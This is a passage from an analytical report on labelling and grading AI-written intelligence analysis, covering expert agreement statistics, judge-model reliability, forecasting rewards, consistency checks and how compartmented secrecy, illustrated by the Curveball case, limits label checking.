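*GeopoliticalQA* (Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to an intelligence labelling project. It used a language model to write questions and answers about 415 public reports on conflicts, sanctions, disinformation and similar subjects. Three analysts who specialise in the field then graded the same 100 items on a three-point scale, using written guidance and the passages each item relied on.

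The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means two graders agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Solopova and colleagues used a version that gives more weight to larger disagreements, and averaged it over the pairs of analysts.

| Question about the item | All three gave the same grade | Kappa |
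|---|---|---|
| Can the passages answer the question? | 78% | 0.42 |
| Is the answer faithful to the passages? | 58% | 0.30 |
| How good is the item overall? | 54% | 0.28 |
| Is the question clear? | 60% | 0.28 |
| Does the question suit the report's purpose? | 71% | 0.12 |
| Does it ask only one thing? | 60% | 0.05 |

All three analysts gave the same grade 63% of the time on average, but the average kappa was only 0.24. Kappa was low partly because one analyst was consistently stricter than the others, and partly because most items got the top grade, which makes chance agreement high, as with the officers who rated most items B2. If chance would produce 82% agreement, two graders who agree on 86% of items have a kappa of (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22.

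Solopova and colleagues say that the analysts mostly agreed on which items were sound and differed over whether an item was good or merely acceptable, so the low kappa doesn't mean that they were guessing. But a developer who is improving an already competent model needs labels that separate good answers from acceptable ones. Telling good answers from terrible ones is easier, but less useful once the model rarely gives terrible ones.

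Agreement was higher in a study of AI-written reports for peacebuilding. In *Towards Automated Situation Awareness*, Nemkova, Polat and colleagues (2025) built a system that gathers news, conflict data and economic figures on a country and writes a report on the situation there. They had GPT-4o and LLaMA 3 each write reports from two prompts for 15 combinations of country and period, making 60 in all. Two senior staff members at the United Nations Development Programme, the kind of reader the reports were meant for, independently judged each one. They answered seven true-or-false questions, such as whether the report seemed complete, and then compared pairs of reports.

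| | GPT-4o, prompt 1 | GPT-4o, prompt 2 | LLaMA 3, prompt 1 | LLaMA 3, prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| True-or-false questions | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Comparisons | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Which report is more accurate? | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Which do you prefer overall? | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

(The paper's text gives 0.54 as the kappa for GPT-4o and 0.57 for LLaMA 3, but its table assigns both figures to GPT-4o.)

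Samet's army captains agreed closely when they ranked combinations of source ratings, which suggested that comparisons might be more reliable than grades. The peacebuilding study doesn't support this, because its two experts agreed at least as well on the true-or-false questions as on the comparisons, and much better for LLaMA 3's reports. On those reports they also agreed more about which they preferred than about which was accurate. The figures are rough because there were so few pairs, but they suggest that experts can prefer the same report without agreeing on the facts.

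Expert agreement can be lower still. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), five experts graded AI analyses of financial reports, and their agreement was close to chance on most qualities. The researchers chose not to treat any one expert's score as ground truth.

Annotators agree much more on narrower factual tasks in cybersecurity. Those for *CTI2TTP* (2026) marked which known attack techniques each sentence of a threat report described, and reached a kappa of 0.76. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers checked whether 25 reports supported more than 1,200 extracted facts and links between them. Their agreement was "substantial", which usually means a kappa above 0.6. Both groups had a fixed list of options and the source text in front of them. Analysts are likely to agree more on labelling tasks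 that resemble these.

Some impressive figures for expert agreement measure how often experts agree with a model, rather than with each other. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the daily work of cyber threat analysts at Microsoft, such as ranking incidents by urgency and explaining who was behind an attack. It reports more than 95% agreement between human experts and a judge model, which is a language model that grades other models' answers. The experts reviewed the judge's verdicts and reasons on about 100 articles, and the researchers revised the judge's instructions over two rounds to fit the experts' comments. The survey of national security officials found that people tend to accept a statement put in front of them, so experts are more likely to agree with a verdict they review than to reach the same one independently.

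Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, developed a checklist for reports written by analysts in security operations centres, the teams that investigate alerts on an organisation's network. They based it on 13 published guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. As a final test, a practitioner and one of the researchers independently applied the checklist to ten real reports. They agreed on whether a report satisfied an item for just over 60% of the items, but two people who used both verdicts equally often would agree on half by guessing. The practitioner and the researcher then discussed and reworded the items on which they had differed most.

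In a later test on 40 real reports and ten written by AI, practitioners rated selected items, and about three people's scores were averaged for each report. The best judge models' scores correlated with these averages at about 0.6. Without a figure for how well the practitioners agreed with one another, it is hard to know whether the remaining difference came from the judge models' errors or from the practitioners' ratings. Solopova and colleagues, who did compare the two kinds of agreement, found that GPT-5.4 matched individual analysts about as often as the analysts matched one another. A judge model that does this well can save a lot of labour, but the analysts it matches often disagree, so equalling their level of agreement is a limited achievement.

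### Dropping the criteria a judge can't apply consistently

A developer can stop training on criteria that produce unreliable grades. *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method for doing this when the grader is a judge model. The method is meant to improve training in which experts write a list of criteria for each question, a judge model decides whether an answer meets each one, and the weighted total becomes the reward. Judge models often give a different verdict when they grade the same answer again. GPT-6 Astra was the steadiest of the three judges compared, but when it graded 100 answers four times each, the total score changed for 24 of them.

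Their method has the judge grade every answer five times on every criterion. Let q be the chance that an answer passes a criterion on any one attempt. The variance of the verdicts then has two parts:

total variance = variance of q between answers + average of q × (1 − q)

Let q be the probability that the judge passes a given answer. Training needs the variance of q across answers to be large, which happens when some answers reliably pass and others reliably fail. The average of q × (1 − q) measures how inconsistent the judge's verdicts are on the same answer. It is zero if the judge always repeats its verdict, and highest if every answer has an even chance of passing.

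In an invented example, a judge applies two criteria to four answers:

| Criterion | Chance that each answer passes | Variance between answers | Judge's inconsistency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names its sources | 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Explains its uncertainty well | 60%, 60%, 40%, 40% | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

With one verdict per answer, a developer sees only the total and can't tell the two criteria apart, since both seem to separate good answers from bad ones. Repeated verdicts on the same answers show that the judge decides almost at random on the second criterion.

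Averaging five verdicts divides the judge's inconsistency by five, so on that criterion it falls from 0.24 to 0.048. The share of the remaining variance that reflects real differences between the answers is:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.048) = 0.17

This share is the Spearman-Brown reliability from the last section, with repeated verdicts in place of raters. Yin and colleagues estimate it for each criterion from 16 answers to the same question. They keep a criterion if the share has at least a 55% probability of being one half or more. They also keep any criterion that its authors weighted very highly, and any with too little evidence to decide.

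Unstable criteria made up more than 40% of the training signal on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. With the filter, a small model's score on new HealthBench questions rose from 46.2 to 49.7 out of 100, and a larger model's from 69.7 to 74.3. Across five test sets in medicine, law, finance and other professions, the small model gained an average of 3.1 points and the larger model 3.7. The comparison method also averaged five verdicts, so the gains came from dropping criteria, not merely from grading more often.

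The small model's score depends heavily on which criteria the method drops. With the same share removed at random, it scored 43.1 on HealthBench, worse than with no filter. With a stricter threshold of 70%, which discarded about a quarter of the criteria, it scored 44.6, also worse than with no filter.

The filter measures whether a judge model gives the same verdict when it repeats a grading. It doesn't measure whether the experts who wrote the criteria were right or whether the judge applied them correctly, so a judge that always rewards confident prose would pass easily. When the researchers set the judge to give its single most likely verdict every time, it became more consistent, but its agreement with human experts fell by more than 15%.

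The retained verdicts agreed with human experts' labels more than 95% of the time, up from 72% with one of the judges on a set of legal and financial questions. Wrong verdicts fell from 28% of all items to 2%, which the filter can't fully explain because it removed only about 15% of the items and doesn't alter the verdicts it keeps. A blind comparison provides better evidence, with experts preferring the filtered model's answers on 72 of 100 health questions and the unfiltered model's on nine.

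Applying the same idea to analysts would be difficult. Unlike a judge model, an analyst would remember their last verdict, and few agencies could have the same analyst grade every answer five times. Using five different analysts would measure differences in their standards as well as their care. The filter might then discard the criteria experts find hardest to judge, including how well a report describes its sources, which is also one of the things models do worst. Protecting these criteria, as Yin and colleagues do with heavily weighted ones, would avoid this, but the agency would still need better labels for them.

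### Finding out why graders disagree

A reward model can't infer why 60% of analysts chose one draft and 40% the other, but the agency can often find out by asking some of them again.

To detect carelessness, the agency can show analysts the same pair of drafts a few weeks later with the order reversed. An analyst with a firm preference who slips one time in five will contradict themselves on about 32% of repeated pairs (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). The agency can therefore use the contradiction rate to calculate the error rate, and then the preference that careful analysts would have shown. In the example at the start of this section, that is (0.74 − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2), or 0.9. Analysts who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are, and some contradictions will come from close pairs rather than carelessness.

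Another test can show whether graders disagree because they have seen different information. If the disagreement disappears once everyone has read the same evidence, information was the cause. An analyst who has read an intercept may reject a draft that seems sound to four colleagues who haven't, and averaging would let the four outvote the only one who has seen the evidence. This happens with public sources too. In Chen and colleagues' study, one AI report pointed out that many of the routers involved in an attack had shipped with a blank administrator password. An expert who reviewed the report had read several articles on the attack without learning this, and another reviewer might have marked the sentence as an invention. When secrecy rules out sharing evidence, graders can at least record which sources their grade relied on.

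If analysts have the same evidence and give steady answers but still disagree, they may be applying different standards. Asking them about particular features of a draft before asking for a preference will show this. Two analysts may agree that a draft gives a probability, cites two reports and puts its caveats last, but disagree about whether it is any good. Intelligence agencies have an advantage over psychiatrists here, because an ODNI directive already settles some of these questions. An analyst who prefers likelihood and confidence in the same sentence, for example, is going against its rules. But the directive doesn't fix how much each standard counts, or how many false alarms are worth one timely warning. Someone responsible for the agency's reports should decide that, since otherwise the answer will depend on who labelled the drafts.

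Some disagreement will remain after all of these checks because the evidence supports more than one reading. A 60–40 split among graders may then fairly describe what anyone can know at the time, and training the model to be more certain would be a mistake.

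## What can stand in for a right answer that comes late or never?

An agency could settle many disputes between graders if it knew which of them was right. The Canadian forecasting study shows how often it wouldn't. Before Mandel and Barnes could score any forecasts, they had to set aside most of what the analysts had written:

| Stage | Judgements left | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| All judgements in the reports | 3,881 | 100% |
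| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 | 60% |
| Forecasts with a number | 1,943 | 50% |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 | 40% |
| Forecasts analysed | 1,514 | 39% |

(The last step removed 30 forecasts by teams and 18 with missing data.)

Few agencies could score even this many. Barnes ran the division and had given his analysts a set of terms with fixed numerical values. He was also tracking outcomes before the study began, which takes a lot of time, as Mandel notes in Policy Options. An agency that started from ordinary reports would have few numbers to work with.

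The scored forecasts were very accurate, and the result changed little when Mandel and Barnes added back some of the forecasts they had excluded. Counting every forecast without a number as 50%, for example, raised the Brier score from 0.074 to 0.097. But they couldn't check the 40% of judgements that weren't plain forecasts this way.

### Judgements that nobody can score

Conditional forecasts made up 15% of the total. "If the president is removed, the army will probably take power" can be checked only if someone removes the president. If there is a one-in-ten chance of that, an office needs about ten such forecasts to get one it can score. Some of the most useful conditional forecasts are about the effects of the government's own choices, such as how a country would respond to sanctions. The government either imposes the sanctions or doesn't, so no one can check the forecast for the option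 it rejects.

Another 25% were explanations, such as why a neighbouring army had mobilised. Later events may never reveal the reason. It may be in another government's files, which historians might read in forty years.

Plain forecasts can also be hard to score. Analysts worded 372 of them so loosely, with terms like "could" or "might", that the division didn't assign them a probability. Another 381 had a probability but no clear outcome, usually because the forecast was imprecise and some events supported it while others contradicted it. If an analyst writes that relations between two countries will worsen, and one of them recalls its ambassador while trade grows, it's hard to say whether the analyst was right.

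Even if a five-year forecast is clear, an agency will probably have replaced its model several times before it learns the result.

Some outcomes are also secret. Secret reporting may be an agency's only way to learn whether a government decided to build a weapon, and it may come from the same source that prompted the forecast. If that source is deceiving the agency, its later reports will seem to confirm the forecast, and the agency will record a wrong forecast as right.

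### When a good warning scores badly

Warnings are hard to score because people act on them. In an invented example, intercepts suggest that a militant group is about to attack an embassy. An attack follows intelligence like this 80% of the time if nobody responds, but 10% of the time if officials close the embassy and the police raid the group's safe houses.

Analyst A puts the chance of an attack at 80%. Analyst B thinks the group is bluffing and says 10%. Officials believe A and act, and no attack takes place. The Brier score for A is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, and for B it is (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. Over many such cases, in which officials always act on A's warning, the averages are:

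- A: 0.1 × 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.58
- B: 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09

B scores far better than A, although only A understood the danger. A model trained on these outcomes would learn to answer 10%, which correctly forecasts how often attacks happen when officials respond as usual. But if officials took the 10% as a reason to do nothing, attacks would follow 80% of the time.

Asking analysts for two probabilities, one if officials act and one if they don't, makes clear what a warning means. But once officials have acted, "80% if nobody acts" can't be scored, because its condition wasn't met. It is better to ask about steps in the plot that happen before anyone responds. If A also forecast that the group had already obtained explosives, the police raid would show whether that was right.

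### Can experts' instincts be trusted without feedback?

If outcomes are scarce, an agency might trust experienced analysts instead. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that this is reasonable when two conditions hold. The expert's field must be regular enough for the available cues to indicate what will happen, and the expert must have had a real chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback. A person's confidence in an intuition is not good evidence that either condition holds.

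Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of a physician who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and, because he didn't wash his hands between patients, infected them. Analyst A in the embassy example has the opposite problem, since each good warning prevents the event that would have shown it was right.

Some intelligence work meets both conditions fairly well. An analyst who identifies vehicles in satellite images sees the same shapes repeatedly, and clearer images may soon show whether the identification was right. An analyst who judges whether a leader will go to war has few comparable cases, and the leader may be trying to hide the decision. Kahneman and Klein also point out that professionals can be skilled at some tasks and not at others, without noticing the difference. The same analyst might therefore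 deserve trust when estimating a missile's range but not when judging the intentions of the government that owns it.

Grading a model's drafts meets the second condition worst of all. Analysts may have years of experience writing reports, but a labeller who picks the better of two drafts normally never learns whether the choice was right. Quick comparisons also leave little time for anything except intuition. The labels may still be right, and careful analysis can succeed where intuition fails, but seniority alone is a poor reason to trust the labels. An agency can provide some of the missing feedback with questions whose answers it knows.

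### Training on public events

News and prediction markets supply thousands of questions with known outcomes, and developers can train a model on those outcomes directly. The model sees only information from before a cut-off date and gives a probability, which a formula scores against what happened. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) scored each forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The model made four forecasts for each question, and training reinforced those that scored above the average of the four.

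Suppose an event happened and the four forecasts were 80%, 60%, 50% and 30%. Their scores are −0.22, −0.51, −0.69 and −1.20, and average −0.66. Training makes the reasoning behind the first two more likely and the reasoning behind the other two less likely. If the event hadn't happened, training would do the reverse. Over many questions, forecasts that match the true chance score best, so training doesn't reward copying the Canadian analysts' excessive caution.

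Turtel and colleagues trained a medium-sized model on 5,120 events. On 293 later questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, and a model seven times its size scored 0.211. The starting point was barely better than always answering 50%. No human labelled anything, because software wrote the questions from news articles and another model looked up the outcomes. (Turtel and colleagues work for a company that generates such data.)

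Yes-or-no questions give noisy feedback, because bad reasoning still leads to the right answer about half the time. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, therefore used mostly questions with short written answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. They generated 745,000 questions from about 248,000 news articles and kept 52,183. Over 40% of the questions that passed their first checks contained the answer, and a model trained without removing these leaks got worse at forecasting. A small model trained on the cleaned data became competitive with much larger ones.

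The choice of reward also changed the model's behaviour. Chandak and colleagues first tried a version of the Brier score in which an answer given with confidence q scores 1 − (1 − q)² if it is right and −q² if it is wrong. At 10% confidence, a right answer scores only 0.19, so guessing on hard questions added little reward, and the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding one point for every right answer cut this to about 4% and improved accuracy. An agency that wants a model to suggest unlikely explanations would face the same choice of reward.

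Better calibration doesn't always bring more knowledge. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 2,113 resolved questions from Polymarket, where people bet on events, and let it search for its own evidence. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, but it had mostly learned to make less confident forecasts. On 265 new questions it scored 0.254, slightly worse than always answering 50%. These questions were hard, because the paper selected ones with no clear favourite in the market. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the end of 2025, scored 0.256, while the market price did better, at 0.189.

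Training can also have the opposite effect. Outcomes are always yes or no, and *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model trained too many times on the same questions may start to give probabilities close to 0% or 100%. The paper treats this as a sign that the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly, and suggests stopping training early. An earlier model, from *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), beat leading models of the time in both accuracy and calibration on 1,265 Polymarket questions, so the problem is avoidable.

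An agency could apply the method to its own archive by giving a model only the reports written before an event. It could also train on live questions. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that stores a model's forecasts, fills in the rewards when the events resolve and then updates the model. The three models tested improved over successive days of training.

The main weakness of this work is its choice of questions. The questions in Turtel and colleagues' study resolved within days or weeks, and all of the work relied on events that the public could verify. Nobody has shown that the skill carries over to a five-year forecast or to an adversary's secret plans. Chandak and colleagues also left out long written forecasts, which are much of what intelligence agencies produce, because it isn't clear how to grade them.

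### Invented problems

A made-up problem can have a right answer even on a question that real events may never settle, such as which tribe a detainee belongs to. In the British experiment, 50 trainee analysts gave a probability for each of four fictional tribes. Their probabilities differed from the right ones by an average of 23 percentage points, compared with 33 for random numbers.

These problems can also be used to teach analysts. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015), 43 analysts solved comparable sets of probability problems before and after brief instruction in how to organise the information. Their answers followed the rules of probability more closely after the instruction.

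Invented problems are most useful for checking labellers without their knowledge. An agency could write a file of 20 reports in which one source is lying, have a model summarise it, and see which analysts notice that the summary relies on the liar. Real cases seldom show clearly whether a source lied, so this may be the only practical way to test source ratings on a useful scale.

But good performance on an invented problem may not carry over to real work. The tribe problem gave exact figures for how common every trait was, which no analyst of a real country has. Even then, the right answer depended on assuming that the man's traits were unrelated within each tribe. A file of invented reports would contain many more assumptions, and its lying source would lie in whatever way the author thought of. A model trained on many such files could learn the habits of the people who wrote them.

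### Parts of a task that a program can check

Some intelligence work produces answers in a standard form. Cyber threat analysts, for example, translate descriptions of software flaws and attacks into codes from public catalogues. *Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that lets a program write data outside its allotted memory because a boundary check is missing. The correct code for this type of flaw is CWE-787, and this particular flaw has a severity score of 7.8 out of 10.

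*Minerva* contains 32,000 training examples from 16 tasks like this one. A program, rather than an analyst, checks each answer against the catalogue and gives a reward between 0 and 1, with partial credit on some tasks. If none of a model's eight attempts at a question is fully right, a second copy of the model may see the answer and write a short explanation of it. The system filters out poor explanations and trains the model on the rest, without including the answer in the question.

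Across four small models and 12 tests, this raised the average score by 15.8 points. Only four of the tests closely matched the training tasks:

| Model | Matching tests, before and after | Other tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.1 → 61.7 | 54.4 → 59.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.9 → 46.4 | 47.2 → 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4 → 49.1 | 38.7 → 55.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.2 → 42.6 | 24.8 → 50.7 |

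The two Llama models improved much more on the matching tests than on the others. The Qwen models seem to show the reverse, but much of their gain on the other tests probably came from learning to reply in the required format. They were raw versions that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, and an answer in the wrong format counted as no answer. The Llama results are therefore a better guide to whether the skill itself carries over to other tests, and they suggest that it doesn't carry very far.

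Political and military analysis has no catalogue of this kind, but a program can check parts of a report, such as whether "likely" appears next to a number between 55% and 80%, or whether a quoted sentence is really in the cited document. It can't check whether the author chose the right documents. The catalogues also rely on people's decisions about where each flaw belonged, so a "correct" answer is one that agrees with those decisions.

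### Consistency between answers

Contradictions between related forecasts can reveal a mistake before the outcome is known. The chance that a naval base reopens by June can't be higher than the chance that it reopens by December. The chances that it does and doesn't reopen by June must add up to 100%. Preferences allow a similar test, since an analyst who prefers draft A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C.

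Working analysts often fail such tests. In the tribe experiment, the four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their sum averaged 154% among analysts who worked in their own way and 177% among those who used the analysis of competing hypotheses. Adjusting each analyst's answers to add up to 100%, which doesn't require knowing the right answer, reduced their average error by about a third.

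Making forecasts consistent is easy, but making them more accurate is harder. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had one model write related versions of each question and another, GPT-5.1, forecast them all separately. They then trained a small model to read the whole set, including the reasoning behind each forecast, and revise the probabilities. They compared this with simpler methods on 1,587 questions:

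| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in errors in totals that should equal 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model reads all the reasoning | 9.3% better | 86% smaller |
| Average of ten forecasts | 6.6% better | 42% smaller |
| Move to the nearest consistent set of numbers | 2.8% better | eliminated |
| Untrained model reconciles the forecasts | 4.0% worse | eliminated |

Making a model's forecasts perfectly consistent can make an individual forecast worse. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that the base will reopen and a 50% chance that it won't. The nearest consistent pair is 60% and 40%. If the base does reopen, this correction lowers the total squared error on the two questions from 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 to 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, but raises the error on the question the policymaker asked from 0.09 to 0.16. The right correction depends on which original answer had better reasons behind it.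 When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from their model, its gain in accuracy fell from 9.3% to 2.7%.

Their method still uses outcomes, because they also trained the small model on how real events had turned out. A model trained only to be consistent could answer 50% to every yes-or-no question and its opposite. It could also build a coherent set of forecasts on a false belief, such as that a foreign leader is dying.

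Consistency is most useful for forecasts that won't resolve for years. Chandak and colleagues tested their model on questions about events up to 2028 and found that training on short-term outcomes had reduced its inconsistencies by 44% on one measure and 19% on another. Earlier research they cite found a strong link between consistency and accuracy in forecasting models. This link makes the result encouraging, but accurate models may be consistent because they know more. If so, forcing a model to be consistent wouldn't give it that knowledge.

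### Would a model learn only what can be checked?

A critic could object that all these methods teach the part of analysis that is easiest to mark. A model might become excellent at applying flaw codes and forecasting elections a short time ahead, but learn nothing about judging a source or explaining a leader's motives. Worse, training might shift its effort away from these skills and towards whatever earns a reward.

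Some skills do carry over. Chandak and colleagues' forecasting model also became better calibrated on science and general knowledge questions, though it had not trained on them for this purpose. A model whose stated confidence matches how often it is right should be more useful in any kind of report. However, those tests had answer keys too. Only human judgement can show whether a skill carries over to work without one, so an agency still needs some human labels.

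*Minerva* also gives a small reason not to rely too heavily on preferences. Alam and colleagues had GPT-5.2 compare the written quality of the models' responses. For the larger Llama model, it preferred two versions trained to imitate worked answers over the *Minerva* version, although they scored 49.7 and 53.7 on the 12 tests and the *Minerva* version scored 60.2. If labels and checks reward different things, an agency needs both. It makes sense to use a reliable check wherever one exists and save analysts' time for the rest. Where there is no such check, developers often rely on agreement among raters, but raters can agree on a mistake.

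### Grading the reasoning or the result

Most judgements that nobody can score still come with reasons, which an analyst can grade immediately. Intelligence agencies already evaluate reports this way. In Policy Options, Mandel contrasts the US directive's tradecraft standards, which hold analysts accountable for their process, with the Canadian study, which scored results. He leaves policymakers to decide how to balance the two.

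A single result is weak evidence of how well an analyst reasoned. Suppose events of some type happen 70% of the time. A careful analyst says 70%, and a careless one always says 50%. The careless analyst gets the better score whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. Over the long run the careful analyst's average score is better by 0.04, but it takes about 84 questions for that gap to reach twice its standard error. An analyst who makes ten scorable forecasts a year would need more than eight years to answer that many.

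*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in AI models. The researchers checked 150 attempts by leading models to answer 30 Polymarket questions for errors such as overstating evidence or changing a probability without good reason. Attempts with such errors predicted the right outcome about as often as attempts without them.

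Chai and colleagues conclude that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. Their result could also mean that the errors they looked for don't matter much to accuracy. The study had only 30 questions, too few to tell which explanation is right.

Their next experiment is better evidence. They trained a model on grades for its reasoning and never showed the grader the outcomes. The model researched each question in stages. After each stage, it summarised its evidence and gave its current probability. The grader, another model, scored each stage on 15 criteria covering its searches, evidence, inferences, probabilities and notes. Each criterion was worth up to 2 points, and the reward was the fraction of the 30 possible points earned, so a stage with 23 points earned 0.77. If the model invented a fact, the stage earned −1 regardless of its other merits.

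| Version of the model | Brier score, 126 Polymarket questions | Brier score, 229 ForecastBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.221 | 0.198 |
| After learning to work in stages | 0.162 | 0.192 |
| After training on grades for reasoning | 0.147 | 0.151 |

Most of the improvement on Polymarket came before the model had received any grades, while nearly all of the improvement on ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting, came from the grades. The model beat several much larger models, but the Polymarket price scored better, at 0.134.

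The same criteria gave mixed results when the model kept all its research in one long text and received a single grade at the end. One training method made its Polymarket forecasts worse than the original model's, and another made them better. Both methods produced better forecasts when each stage had its own grade, though for the second the difference was small. Grading reasoning may therefore work best in small steps. This would suit analysts, who can judge more easily whether one inference follows from one report than whether a ten-page assessment is sound. But Chai and colleagues used a model as the grader, and they didn't train the same model on outcomes for comparison. Analysts would disagree with one another and share biases, and they might all give high marks to a confident, well-organised argument for a false conclusion.

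The two approaches can correct each other. An agency could have analysts grade the reasoning behind several hundred resolved forecasts, one criterion at a time and without knowing the results, then check which grades went with better Brier scores. If forecasts with high marks for considering alternatives were more accurate, while marks for clear structure made no difference, the agency would have reason to give the first criterion more weight when grading explanations, conditional forecasts and warnings. No agency appears to have published such a test. The questions that resolve are also mostly short-term and clearly worded, so the reasoning that works on them may not work on others.

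## How does secrecy limit the checking of labels?

A grader has to read a secret report to judge whether an inference follows from it, but many of the people best qualified to judge are not allowed to read it. Compartments, which restrict access to named people, therefore limit who can give a label and, even more, who can check it.

### One label and four people

No agency has published how it would handle labels in a compartment, so this example is invented. An official at a foreign port tells a CIA officer that the navy has ordered fuel for a disused base. The officer's report leaves out the official's name and calls him a source with good access. This report and a similar one from an allied intelligence service go into a compartment with 12 members. An analyst among the 12 asks a model whether the base will reopen. The model answers that this is likely and that two independent sources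 support it. The analyst compares the answer with both reports and gives it full marks for describing its sources.

In fact the port official had talked to both services, so there was only one source.

| Person | Source's name | The two reports | Model's answer | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA officer who runs the source | Yes | Only the officer's own | No | No |
| Analyst who gives the grade | No | Both | Yes | Yes |
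| Second reader outside the compartment | No | Neither | With secret passages removed | Yes |
| Engineer who trains the model | No | Neither | Perhaps | Yes |

Only someone who could compare the CIA's name for the source with the allied service's name could find the mistake, and nobody in the table can do that. The second reader can check that the answer uses "likely" properly and states its confidence level in a separate sentence. If she doubts the claim about two sources, the analyst can correctly reply that she hasn't read the reports.

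A reviewer in her position can see only the writing, so she grades that. If she approves the label, the agency will record that two people checked it, although only one of them saw the evidence. Adding reviewers from inside the compartment would help, but perhaps four of its 12 members know the subject, and a reliable grade may take about seven people.

The most sensitive subjects will have the fewest labels, which can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on ordinary subjects and 60% of the time on the most sensitive ones. If these make up 2% of the test questions, the model scores 0.98 × 90 + 0.02 × 60, or about 89%. If they make up 30% of the questions analysts ask, it is right only 81% of the time in use.

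The remaining fault, one source that looks like two, has already contributed to a famous intelligence failure.

### Curveball

In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate stated that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants for making them. Both claims were wrong. The *Case Study* in the presidential WMD Commission's 2005 report traces the claim about mobile plants almost entirely to one Iraqi émigré, code-named Curveball. The National Security Archive (2007) gives his real name as Rafid Ahmed Alwan.

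German intelligence interviewed him and passed his statements to Defense HUMINT, the Pentagon service that collected information from human sources. Defense HUMINT sent them on to analysts without trying to find out whether he was honest, because it saw itself as a conduit and thought vetting was the analysts' job. But analysts who never meet a source can check only whether his story is consistent, is technically plausible and fits the access he claims to have had.

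Curveball supplied about 100 reports on the mobile plants. Three other people supplied one each, and analysts took these as confirmation. One of the three withdrew his story after the invasion. Defense HUMINT had already declared another a fabricator in May 2002, but the estimate still attributed its judgement to "multiple sensitive sources" and said that the intelligence agencies considered Curveball credible. The agencies apparently meant only that what he described was technically possible, but an ordinary reader would have thought they trusted him.

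Different people lacked different facts:

| What was known | Who knew it | Who didn't | Did secrecy cause the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Curveball was like under questioning | German intelligence | US agencies, which couldn't question him until March 2004 | Yes |
| By early 2001, his German handlers found him "out of control" | CIA operations officers and the CIA's weapons analysts | Analysts at other agencies | Largely |
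| The biological judgements rested mostly on one man | The CIA's weapons analysts | Others who negotiated the estimate, and its readers | Partly |
| One supporting source was a fabricator | Defense HUMINT, and those who had read its notice | Others who negotiated the estimate; Secretary of State Colin Powell | No, the notice wasn't attached to the report |
| A German official had said in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator | Several CIA officers and managers | Powell, who used his claims at the United Nations in February 2003 | No, managers didn't pass it on |

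The third column matters most for labels. Analysts at other agencies could have marked the estimate's description of its sources as excellent and had no way to discover their mistake. CIA reports at the time usually didn't indicate whether several of them came from the same person. They also gave little detail about sources. One report on an alleged uranium deal described its source, a former US ambassador, as a contact with excellent access and no established reporting record.

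Secrecy between allies made this worse. Foreign services refused to identify two other sources in the Iraq case, one of whom reported on biological weapons, because they feared leaks. The WMD Commission warns that services that exchange reports without saying where they came from can mistake copies of one story for independent confirmation.

One source can affect judgements on a different subject. A senior analyst of chemical weapons told the commission that he and his colleagues had been moving towards the view that Iraq had few chemical weapons. Curveball's claims about biological weapons changed their minds, because they thought a country hiding one kind was probably hiding the other. A developer who collected labels on both subjects would think the labels were separate pieces of evidence.

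### What secrecy didn't cause

The CIA's weapons analysts knew many of the reasons to doubt Curveball and believed him anyway. They knew about his handlers' complaints. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though that service was inclined to believe much of his story. Satellite images from 2001 showed a wall across the route his trailers supposedly took. The analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites.

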